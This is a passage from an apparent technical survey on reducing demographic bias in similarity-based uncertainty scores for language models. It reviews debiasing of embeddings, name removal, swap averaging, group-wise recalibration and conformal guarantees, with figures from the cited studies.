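Suppose "He called the doctor" has a component of 0.3 along g, "The nurse called the doctor" has −0.3, and their similarity is 0.70. Removing the g component by projection raises the similarity to 0.87, so a cut-off of 0.75 no longer separates them. If both components were 0.3, the similarity would drop slightly, to 0.67. The developer would have to choose the cut-off again after any such change. But if the question is whether the brother or the sister called, "he" and "she" are different answers, and projection could merge them.

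Later methods use labelled examples to find the relevant directions. LEACE (2023) changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies LEACE to embeddings of whole documents to remove incidental features that distort similarity. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) aim to prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute too, using a projection that makes the groups' vectors follow the same distribution. Their method can remove more or less information as needed. Both LEACE and this method erase the attribute even when it is the answer.

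### Bias that remains after projection

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue that debiasing mostly hides bias. They examined two methods for debiasing word vectors and could still recover gender from the distances between words that the methods had supposedly made neutral. For example, "nurse" and "receptionist" can stay close together even when neither is closer to "she" than to "he".

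Dev and colleagues expect their projection to avoid this problem because it treats all words alike, whereas an earlier method first sorted them into gendered and neutral words. Their results don't show whether they are right, because the remaining bias could come from either the word vectors or the stereotypes in SNLI's training sentences.

Gender information that a classifier can recover from vectors is harmless if it doesn't affect how answers are compared. But embedding models compare answers by the distance between their vectors, so this information can change the scores. After projection, replacing "he" with "she" might no longer change any score, while two answers that name different stereotypically female jobs might still look too similar. An audit that swaps only the pronouns would miss this because it doesn't change the job titles.

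### Training on swapped text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of the training text with the gendered words swapped, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". One version leaves pronouns unchanged when they refer to a named person, to avoid sentences that call Elizabeth a king. But if "Tom" and "he" appear in a sentence about a successful executive, the copy repeats the sentence unchanged and strengthens the association between men and success.

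Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, also swapped names. They paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names from US records, matched by frequency and by how strongly they indicate gender. If the common name James were paired with the rare name Sybil, most mentions of Sybil in the new text would come from sentences about James, and Sybil would become another male name to the model. They also swapped a random half of the documents instead of adding a swapped copy of every document, which keeps word frequencies more natural.

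The researchers trained word vectors on news text and on Wikipedia, then checked whether the 1,000 most gendered words still clustered by gender. Randomly swapping gendered words and names in the text reduced this clustering by 58% on news and 39% on Wikipedia. An older projection method, extended with the same names, reduced it by 11% and 1%. After swapping, a classifier could still identify the gender association of 88.9% of the words from their Wikipedia vectors, so swapping weakened the hidden bias that Gonen and Goldberg describe but did not remove it.

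Projection also damaged knowledge that a scoring model needs. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the best projection variant got 27.1% wrong on news vectors, up from 9.3% before debiasing. On Wikipedia, errors rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. Swapping caused no such loss, but it was slightly less effective than projection at reducing direct associations between gendered words and topics such as careers. It also requires pairs to swap. The researchers suggest that names could be paired by race too, but expect good pairs to be hard to find. A list of male and female pairs also leaves out non-binary people.

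Retraining may also move bias within a model. *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) compared RoBERTa with FairBERTa, a version retrained on anti-stereotypical data. The neurons it linked to social bias were about as numerous in FairBERTa, but had shifted from deep layers to shallow ones. Suppressing such neurons directly is also risky. Suppressing neurons chosen by one method brought RoBERTa-base close to neutral on StereoSet, but its score for choosing sensible over unrelated sentences fell from 91.7 to 30.6.

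### Adapters for comparing texts

*BERTScore is Unfair* also tests two remedies for bias in evaluation metrics. One replaces the underlying BERT model with a version trained from scratch on Wikipedia text with swapped words. The other takes less compute. It adds small trainable layers, called adapters, and leaves the original model's parameters unchanged.

The adapters learn from about 800,000 examples. In half of them, the researchers took a sentence c₁, swapped its gendered words to make c₂, and replaced those words with neutral ones such as "person" to make a reference r. Training minimises

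[M(c₁, r) − M(c₂, r)]²,

where M is the metric's score, so the two versions should end up equally similar to the reference. The other half are ordinary sentence pairs, on which the adapted metric learns to reproduce its original scores. Without them, training could succeed by giving every pair the same score.

The table shows each metric's gender bias, on the 0-to-100 scale used earlier, and the correlation between its scores and human ratings of translations.

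| Metric and language model | Remedy | Bias before | Bias after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, BERT-large | Swapped training text | 4.39 | 2.09 | 0.796 | 0.794 |
| MoverScore, BERT-large | Swapped training text | 6.68 | 1.86 | 0.789 | 0.777 |
| BERTScore, BERT-large | Adapter | 4.39 | 2.69 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| BERTScore, BERT-base | Adapter | 8.73 | 4.21 | 0.796 | 0.794 |
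| BLEURT, BERT-base | Adapter | 29.97 | 10.46 | 0.766 | 0.807 |
| BARTScore, BART-base | Adapter | 3.67 | 2.35 | 0.775 | 0.767 |

Bias fell by 36% to 72%, and the metrics correlated with human ratings about as well as before. The largest drop in correlation in these tests was for BARTScore on summaries, from 0.325 to 0.307. After its bias was cut by 65%, BLEURT was still more biased than an untreated BERTScore with either BERT model, so choosing a different comparison method can reduce bias more than treating the original one.

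These results probably make the adapters look slightly better than they are, because the bias test has the same form as their training examples. The researchers addressed only gender bias. A correlation with human ratings is also weak evidence about errors near a cut-off, where a small change in similarity can cause two different answers to be treated as the same.

The same idea would suit a scoring model if both answers changed together. With s for the similarity score, a′ and b′ for the swapped answers and y for a human judgment of whether a and b mean the same, the training could minimise

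[s(a, b) − s(a′, b′)]² + [s(a, b) − y]².

Human judgments are a better target than the model's original scores, which contain the bias the training is supposed to remove. No published work seems to have trained a scoring model for uncertainty this way.

A developer could limit an adapter's side effects by using it only when it seems relevant. *Acmite* (2026) does this for language models that generate text, switching its adapter on when the input is similar enough to a stored set of stereotype-related concepts. In uncertainty scoring, the adapter should be either on or off for all ten answers to a question, because switching it on for only some of them could split answers that agree.

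The choice of bias test affects how good a remedy looks. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that several existing methods reduced bias on one benchmark but increased it on another. Its own method moved BERT's gender score on the CrowS-Pairs benchmark from 58.01 to exactly 50, the ideal value. CrowS-Pairs measures which sentences a model assigns higher probability, and Felkner and colleagues found that such measures hardly correlate with bias in entailment.

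### Removing names before the comparison

Changing the input requires no training. Manchanda and Shivaswamy had a language model (Gemini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) delete the names of people, places and organisations from each text before embedding it. They found that this removed names more accurately than standard name-recognition software.

Their first task used the ten triplets on which 13 of the 14 models had done worse than chance. Deleting the names raised AUROC to at least 0.94 for every model. In one triplet, Alejandro runs to the shop for a cold drink. With msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, this text's similarity to a paraphrase about Hiroki rose from 0.58 to 0.80, while its similarity to a text in which Alejandro has given up shop-bought drinks fell from 0.69 to 0.47.

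The ten triplets were written to expose the problem, which makes large gains easier to show. Gains were much smaller on the second task, which used 100 texts, each with 16 machine-written and 10 human-written summaries. The researchers scored each machine summary by its highest similarity to a human one and correlated these scores with human ratings of relevance. Deleting names raised the rank correlation for 13 of the 14 models, for example from 0.262 to 0.344 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and from 0.366 to 0.382 for text-embedding-3-large. It lowered the correlation for voyage-3-lite from 0.359 to 0.322. Gemini's rank correlation rose slightly, but its Pearson correlation fell from 0.456 to 0.436.

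Deleting names fails when the name is the answer, because "Haiti" and "Ghana" both become blanks and the entropy drops to 0. It also removes who did what, since "Alejandro paid Jelani" and "Jelani paid Alejandro" both become "paid". Manchanda and Shivaswamy suggest removing only the names that don't matter for the intended use.

In uncertainty scoring, a simple version of that rule would treat a name as background if it appears in the question and as content if it appears only in the answers. For "In which country was Jelani born?", the program would replace "Jelani" everywhere and keep the countries. The rule needs an exception for questions that ask the model to choose between named people, but distinct placeholders such as "Person A" and "Person B" would still keep those answers apart.

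Placeholders did slightly worse than deletion on the ten triplets. Deletion had the higher AUROC for nine models and placeholders for three, with two ties. The largest difference was for msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, which scored 0.955 with deletion and 0.875 with placeholders. The results depend on the exact placeholder, so a developer should test a few. For facts, the small loss in AUROC seems worth accepting, because placeholders keep distinctions that deletion removes.

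The method requires an extra model call for each text, and it works only if the program recognises names from all groups equally well. If it replaces a name in one answer but misses it in another, it would create a new difference between the answers. Pronouns also remain, because the researchers' prompt tells the model to keep them. Group words and dialect remain too.

### Averaging over swapped versions

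Another option is to keep natural names but stop the score from depending on which name appears. The program makes K versions of a question and its stored answers, replacing the original name with a different name from a fixed list each time. If Tₖ is the k-th replacement, Y the set of answers and U the uncertainty score, the averaged score is

Ū(Y) = (1/K) Σ U(Tₖ(Y)).

Two sets of answers that differ only in the name produce the same K versions, so they get the same averaged score. This makes the swap effect S zero by construction for any names the program replaces correctly. Manchanda and Shivaswamy's procedure for making 20 versions of a plot could produce the texts, though they used it only to measure bias. It gives different people different names, so "Alejandro paid Jelani" stays distinct from "Jelani paid Alejandro." No published study seems to have tested this kind of averaging on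 uncertainty scores.

Averaging can equalise scores without making them more accurate. In the earlier invented example, consistent answers scored 0.06 nats on average for group A and 0.25 for group B. Averaging over a list with equally many names from each group would give both about 0.15, which would help content about group B but harm content about group A.

A vote on each pair of answers might reduce errors for both groups. The program would compare the pair in every version and treat the answers as equivalent if the model classifies them as equivalent in most versions. If each version has an independent 10% chance of a false split, a majority of five versions is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an awkward phrase that causes an error under one name will often cause one under another.

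The answering model doesn't have to run again, but scoring takes many times more computation. Comparing nine answers with a first one in both directions takes 18 runs of an entailment model, or 360 with 20 versions of the answers. An alternative that takes less computation is to rewrite every set of answers with one name that the scoring model handles well. The score then no longer depends on the original name, and the developer can choose the replacement by measuring error rates on answers that people have already grouped.

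Neither approach corrects for differences in the answers themselves, such as answer lengths that vary more for one group. Both also fail when a swap changes which answers are equivalent.

### Replacing the scoring model

Exact text matching has no learned stereotypes, and *Anchor and Check* found that it can rank short answers better than a small entailment model. But it could still treat groups differently. Names from languages with other scripts often have several English spellings, so exact matching would split a name like "Mohammed" (also spelled "Muhammad") into different answers more often than "John". It would also count nearly all longer answers as different, even when they mean the same thing.

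Replacing the entailment model with an embedding model doesn't seem to hurt overall performance. Raveendran and colleagues got the best or joint-best AUROC with their embedding method in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, although many of the differences from ordinary semantic entropy were within the margin of error. They didn't test social bias. Luo and Glass found that an entailment model linked professions to gender more evenly than the embedding model SimCSE did, which suggests that the switch could make gender bias worse.

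A general-purpose language model can judge equivalence more directly. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a model the question and two answers and asks whether they "give the same answer to the question". It then computes

e(a, b) = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

from the probabilities of the first word of the reply. A new answer joins the best-matching group if e is at least 0.5 and otherwise starts its own. Grouping the answers takes a few dozen short runs per question. This wording should avoid some of the false splits that two-way entailment causes when one answer gives more detail than another. It doesn't guarantee better grouping overall, however. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, an entailment model that compared the answers without the question agreed with human groupings about as well as a language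 model did.

Most of the evidence on social bias in language-model judges concerns a different task, choosing the better of two responses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve kinds of bias, including gender and race, by changing details that shouldn't affect the verdict. Most judges showed severe bias of many kinds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model from early 2025, was highly susceptible to several. The bias could be smaller when judges decide whether two answers agree, because that is less subjective than deciding which is better. Newer models may also do better, though Felkner and colleagues' results suggest that their labels would improve more than their probabilities.

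Telling the judge to take a particular group's perspective does not reliably reduce bias. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave judges demographic profiles on subjective tasks and compared their verdicts with those of people from each group. The profiles moved the judges closer to some groups and further from others, especially minority groups, so the average effect was small.

On this evidence, replacing the scoring model changes the bias, but nobody has shown that it reliably reduces it. A developer can compare models with little effort by auditing them all on the same stored answers. The comparison should also cover how each model is set up. For example, BARTScore can measure how probable the candidate text is given the reference, or how probable the reference is given the candidate text, and *BERTScore is Unfair* found that most of BARTScore's gender bias came from the first of these.

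### Whether debiasing damages uncertainty estimates

Debiasing could make a model fairer but its uncertainty scores less useful. Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models* on two kinds of text classifier. One classified tweets as happy or sad, with tweets in African American and standard American English as the groups. The other predicted occupations from biographies of men and women. They applied seven debiasing methods and measured how well uncertainty scores identified the predictions to reject. Their main measure was the error rate among the predictions kept, averaged over all rejection rates, so lower is better.

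When the test data had the same imbalances as the training data, fairer models generally did worse on the rejection measure, where higher values are worse, and accuracy alone didn't show much of the decline. On the biographies, resampling the training data to balance the genders lowered accuracy by only 0.9% in relative terms but raised the rejection measure by more than 25%. Penalizing unequal losses between groups lowered accuracy by 1.5% and raised the measure by 34%.

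When the researchers balanced the groups within each class of the test data, five of the methods improved fairness, accuracy and rejection together on tweets, and several improved fairness on biographies with little or no loss. Part of the apparent loss on the unbalanced data therefore arose because relying on the imbalance raised the model's scores. The best compromise overall was to reweight the training examples so that every combination of group and label counted equally.

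The projection method's rejection results on tweets were so poor that the researchers left it out of their main plots. On biographies, it raised fairness only from 90.5 to 91.0 out of 100. A developer who projects group information out of a scoring model should therefore check how well the resulting scores separate right answers from wrong ones, even if the model's accuracy has not dropped.

Rejecting uncertain predictions also changed which models looked fair. On biographies, the model trained with the penalty was about as fair as the other debiased models when every prediction was kept. Once people handled the most uncertain 15% of cases, it was much less fair than they were, and less fair than the untreated model.

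These classifiers estimated their own uncertainty, so the size of the effects may not carry over to scoring models. In a follow-up, *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) applied LEACE only to predictions that seemed likely to be biased, which brought the results closer to those of methods that require retraining. They chose the predictions using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which identified biased predictions better than standard uncertainty scores did. This is a reason not to limit a remedy to the answers that a system already flags as uncertain.

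## Recalibrating scores by group

A developer can leave the scoring model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. In the earlier invented example with groups A, B and C, the system flagged every answer with an entropy above 0.3 nats. Of the flagged answers about group A, 133 out of 323 were right (41%). For group B, 490 out of 680 were right (72%), because false splits had caused many of the flags. To recalibrate, the developer measures these rates on answers already known to be right or wrong, then converts a flag into a confidence of 41% for group A and 72% for group B.

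This corrects the whole mismatch between score and correctness, whichever model caused it. It also preserves warranted differences between groups.

### Calibration within a group

Let X be an answer, or a single claim in a longer answer, and f(X) its confidence. Let Y be 1 if X is correct and 0 if not, and let g(X) be 1 if X belongs to the group. The calibration error at confidence p is

Δ(p, g) = E[Y − f(X) | f(X) = p, g(X) = 1],

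where E stands for the average. It is positive when the confidence is too low. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, summarise a group's errors as

gASCE(f, g) = E[Δ(p, g)² | g(X) = 1],

the group average squared calibration error, which weights each confidence level by how often it occurs in the group. A score is α-*multicalibrated* for a set of groups if

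gASCE(f, g) < α / P(g(X) = 1)

for every group in the set. The groups may overlap, so a claim can count towards "women", "athletes" and "women athletes" at once. Without overlap, a developer could simply calibrate each group separately.

Dividing by the group's share of the data makes the condition much looser for small groups. With α = 0.001, the limit is 0.002 for a group that makes up half the data, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, the limit is 0.1, or about 32 points. A developer should publish the error for each group, because multicalibrated scores can still have large errors for a small minority.

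A confidence score based on entailment can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some demographic groups. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed confidence with the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT. Over all the answers, confidence was close to the share that were correct. Calibration was also satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The study doesn't show whether the entailment model or Mistral caused the difference.

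Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree to sort questions into eight groups with similar calibration errors, based on the answering model's internal vectors, and fitted a separate increasing curve for each group to convert scores to confidence. On questions about who composed a song, one curve for all the data lowered Mistral's Brier score from 0.242 to 0.203, and separate curves lowered it to 0.190. On birth dates, the separate curves barely improved on the single curve overall (0.1021 against 0.1025), though they brought confidence closer to accuracy within nationality groups. They had no advantage on the open-ended questions in the study.

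### Correcting one bin at a time

Iterative grouped histogram binning is an algorithm that recalibrates scores for overlapping groups. It rounds all scores to a grid, finds the combination of score and group with the worst error, corrects it, and repeats.

Suppose scores are rounded to tenths, and the calibration data contain 100 claims about women with a score of 0.6. If 80 of these claims are correct, the algorithm raises their score by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, to 0.8.

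The method chose this bin because it ranks candidates by their share of the data times their squared error, which here is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. A bin of 20 claims with an error of 0.3 would rank lower, at 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018. The ranking value is also how much the correction improves the Brier score over the whole dataset, so correcting the group doesn't reduce accuracy elsewhere in the calibration data.

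The step is repeated because groups can overlap. Suppose 40 of the 100 claims are also about athletes, and only 25 of those 40 (62.5%) are correct, although their score is now 0.8. If no other claims about women or athletes have that score, a later step lowers the score of these 40 to 0.6, the nearest value on the grid. Of the other 60 claims about women, 55 are correct, so another step raises their score to 0.9.

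Detommaso and colleagues cite a proof that the process ends after fewer than 4/α² rounds if the error rates are known exactly. In practice, a developer has to estimate these rates, and some bins hold very few examples. To reduce overfitting, the researchers correct scores over larger sets, such as all claims in a group that score 0.6 or lower.

Regression offers a simpler route. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from the score s to a probability, and the grouped version adds a term for each group:

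confidence = σ(λ₀ + λ₁s + Σ λ_g g(X)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each λ_g shifts the curve for one group. Fitting the curve makes average confidence equal average accuracy within every group in the calibration data. This is weaker than multicalibration, because a group's calibration errors at high and low confidence can still cancel out.

### Biographies of 8,541 people

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024; revised 2025) reports the most detailed test of these methods on demographic groups. Liu and Wu had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct each write biographies of 8,541 people taken from a collection of real Google queries. Llama 2 then split its own biographies into 206,620 single claims and Mistral's into 297,714.

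For the self-consistency score, the answering model wrote four more biographies of each person. A search program picked the five most relevant claims from each biography, and the scoring model, an entailment-style model called AlignScore, rated whether they supported the original claim. The score is the share of the four biographies that support the original claim, so it is usually close to 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1.

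Liu and Wu grouped people using data from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used gender, nationality in four broad regions, whether the person plays professional sport, whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many properties Wikidata lists for them. The last is a rough measure of how much information about the person is online. They formed subgroups from single attributes and pairs of attributes, then dropped any that made up less than 5% of the test data, which left 77 overlapping subgroups. They fitted the corrections on 80% of the people, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

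The table shows the squared calibration errors after Platt scaling, with and without group terms. The other two scores use no scoring model. For P(True), the answering model judges whether each claim is true, and for stated confidence, it rates its confidence from 1 to 5.

| Answering model | Score | Overall, ordinary Platt scaling | Worst group, ordinary Platt scaling | Worst group, with group terms |
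|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Self-consistency | 0.00022 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 | P(True) | 0.00036 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| Llama 2 | Stated confidence | 0.00013 | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| Mistral | Self-consistency | 0.00029 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| Mistral | P(True) | 0.00047 | 0.071 | 0.006 |
| Mistral | Stated confidence | 0.00034 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

For Llama 2's self-consistency score, the squared error in the worst subgroup was about 263 times the overall squared error. Squaring exaggerates the ratio. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 points in the worst subgroup, about 16 times as much. Adding group terms cut the 24 points to 8, which is still enough to put some claims on the wrong side of a threshold.

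Iterative binning reduced the worst-group error less than the regression did, to 0.015. But it lowered the error for every subgroup compared with ordinary binning, while the regression slightly raised the error for a few subgroups that had started with tiny errors. Including group terms in the regression also improved the overall Brier score for Llama 2's self-consistency, from 0.152 to 0.143.

The study doesn't isolate AlignScore's bias, and two of its results suggest that most of the gap has another source. First, the worst-group errors for P(True) and stated confidence are at least as large, and neither score involves AlignScore. Second, the five groups that gained most from the group terms all consist of people with few Wikidata properties. With Llama 2, the worst group was people from Europe or the Middle East with few properties. After ordinary Platt scaling, women with few properties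 had an error of 0.024, compared with 0.0016 for all women from Asia and the Pacific. Obscurity therefore seems to matter much more here than gender or region. If the models get more facts wrong about obscure people, a single curve for everyone will be overconfident about them even with an unbiased scoring model.

Both answering models date from 2023, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to current models. The method doesn't depend on the answering model. Running the swap test on stored answers could show how much of the error comes from AlignScore.

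### Guarantees for whole answers

A biography with 24 claims can contain an error even if each claim has a well-calibrated confidence of 95%. Conformal prediction addresses this by deleting claims that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold so that, in a chosen share of biographies, every remaining claim is true.

To find the threshold, a program takes n biographies with labelled claims and computes the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims from each one. It sorts these n values and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. With 99 biographies and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest value. The guarantee assumes that new biographies come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

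The 90% target also applies only to the average across all biographies. Suppose 900 biographies are about well-known people and 100 are about obscure ones, and an error remains in 63 of the first set and 37 of the second. The system meets its target exactly, since 900 of the 1,000 biographies are free of errors, but only 63% of the biographies of obscure people are.

*Group-conditional* conformal prediction requires the target to hold within each group. If the groups don't overlap, the program can compute a separate threshold for each one. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this for groups such as types of medical question in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, and note that small groups get more cautious thresholds, which keep fewer claims. If a group has nine labelled biographies and the target is 90%, the rule picks the highest of the nine values. With only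 eight biographies, the rule needs a ninth value that doesn't exist, so the system has to delete every claim.

Liu and Wu tested two methods for overlapping groups, an iterative method that resets the threshold for the worst group at each step and a regression with group terms. Ordinary conformal methods met their targets overall, but their average miss across the subgroups was up to about 10 percentage points. Both grouped methods reduced the average miss, though by much less than the tenfold reductions seen for calibration. The table shows the five groups that improved most and the five that worsened most for Llama 2 with a 90% target.

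| Method | Five most improved groups, average miss | Five most worsened groups, average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative thresholds | 3.3 → 1.8 points | 2.3 → 2.9 points |
| Regression with group terms | 5.8 → 1.9 points | 1.8 → 2.7 points |

Picking the extremes after seeing the results exaggerates both the gains and the losses. The gains may be modest because there is less data. In calibration, each claim is an example, but here each biography counts as one, which leaves about 6,800 examples instead of about 165,000. On a second dataset of only 683 people, the grouped methods made almost no difference.

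Newer methods let the threshold vary with features of the input. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports that this is more reliable within subgroups than using a single global threshold.

### Groups that nobody has named

A developer may not know in advance which groups' scores need correcting. MCGrad, a method developed at Meta (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), needs only a list of features such as age and country. A set of small decision trees uses these features and the current confidence to search for regions where the confidence is wrong. Correcting one region can make the confidence less accurate in another, so MCGrad repeats the process with the corrected confidences until results on held-out data stop improving.

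On eleven public datasets of survey, medical and financial records, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across a very large set of possible groups, compared with 12% for the next-best method. In live tests at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. None of the public datasets involved uncertainty scores for language models, but a developer could supply the entropy, the length of the answers and the frequency of the name to MCGrad as features.

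Naming the groups still has some value. When Tax and colleagues measured error only on a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad's average reduction was 54%, against 51% for a competitor that had received the list, and MCGrad was best on only five of the eleven datasets. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. It recalibrates language models that judge which of two answers is better, using embeddings of the text in place of named groups. Part of the bias that may remain for a group depends on the product

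λ × φ,

where λ is the part of the judge's error that the embeddings don't capture, and φ is the part of group membership that they don't capture. If the embeddings fully capture either one, the product is zero. Adding the group label as an input makes φ zero. Without the label, an embedding model that represents rare names poorly could miss both the group and the errors about it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for the regions directly. They train a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then average the outcome minus the confidence, Y − f(X), over each input's neighbours. The average is positive where confidence is too low and negative where it is too high. They tested twelve language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset pairs, calibration error in the worst region was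 at least 0.06 higher than overall, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. Correcting confidence locally reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions, and did so more consistently than methods that use only the score.

These regions have no labels, so someone still has to check whether an overconfident region consists of, say, questions about people from one country. The method also assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave open-ended answers to future work.

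### Labels, group membership and small groups

All these methods need a set of answers whose correctness is known. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (October 2026), Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata call the need for representative labelled data the most significant limitation of multicalibrating language models. A correction fitted to trivia questions may fail on medical ones.

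Methods that use named groups also need to know which group each new answer concerns. Wikidata has this information for public figures, but not for a patient or a job applicant. Guessing the group from a first name would lead to the wrong correction for some people, and asking people for their group means collecting sensitive information.

Scores for the smallest minorities are the hardest to correct because the estimates rest on few claims, and errors in those scores are also the easiest to miss in an average. If 80 of 100 independent claims are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If 8 of 10 are correct, it is about 25 points, so the correction could easily be larger than the error it is meant to remove. Claims from one biography also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of claims.

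Biased labels are a worse problem because recalibration fits the scores to them. Suppose the scores for group B are calibrated at 0.8, but an automatic grader marks one in ten correct answers about the group as wrong. The labels then show 72% accuracy, and recalibration lowers the confidence to 0.72. This introduces an error of 8 points, but the calibration error measured against the biased labels is zero.

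The existing studies could have this problem. Chen and colleagues used a DeBERTa entailment model to decide which answers were correct. They checked 50 of its decisions by hand and found no errors, but 50 is too few to compare nationalities. Liu and Wu used Llama 2 7B to check claims against Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention could count as false. This is probably more common for obscure people, so part of the apparent overconfidence about them may come from labeling errors.

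Bias in an entailment model can also affect conformal guarantees. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), an entailment model can test whether a reference supports a claim. The guarantee then applies to what the model accepts, which may differ from what is true. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that grading the answers again won't necessarily reveal the bias. People need to label a sample from each group, as in an audit.

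### When the score ranks answers badly

Recalibration works best when a group's scores are shifted but still in the right order. In the earlier example, AUROC was perfect within each group, but a single threshold flagged every correct answer about group B. Using a separate calibration curve for each group would remove that unfairness completely.

But an increasing curve never changes the order of scores within a group, so it can't fix a score that ranks that group's answers badly. In the example at the start of this section, all 680 flagged answers about group B get a confidence of 72%. A system that requires 70% shows them all, including 190 wrong ones, and a system that requires 75% withholds them all, including 490 right ones. Using the exact entropy instead of a flag would help here, because one false split raises the entropy less than an even division of the answers does. But if the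 scoring model's errors give right and wrong answers the same entropies, no curve can separate them.

Grimbly measured the effect of this limit in the comparison of English with African languages. Fitting a separate Platt curve for each language cut calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05. Grimbly then measured the share of questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. This share was 7.6% before recalibration and 7.5% afterwards on the held-out half of the questions. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to about 51%.

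Improving the ranking takes information that the score doesn't contain. Fedorova and colleagues add groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether that reasoning considers several plausible answers. Among computer-security answers with a confidence of 70% to 80%, accuracy was 50% when the reasoning considered several plausible answers and 91% when it didn't. Taken together, these answers looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four benchmarks.

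The same approach could use signs of a scoring error, such as a large difference in length between answers that the scoring model has put in separate clusters. Comparing the answers again with a better scoring model is a more direct remedy, and it can change the order of the scores within a group.
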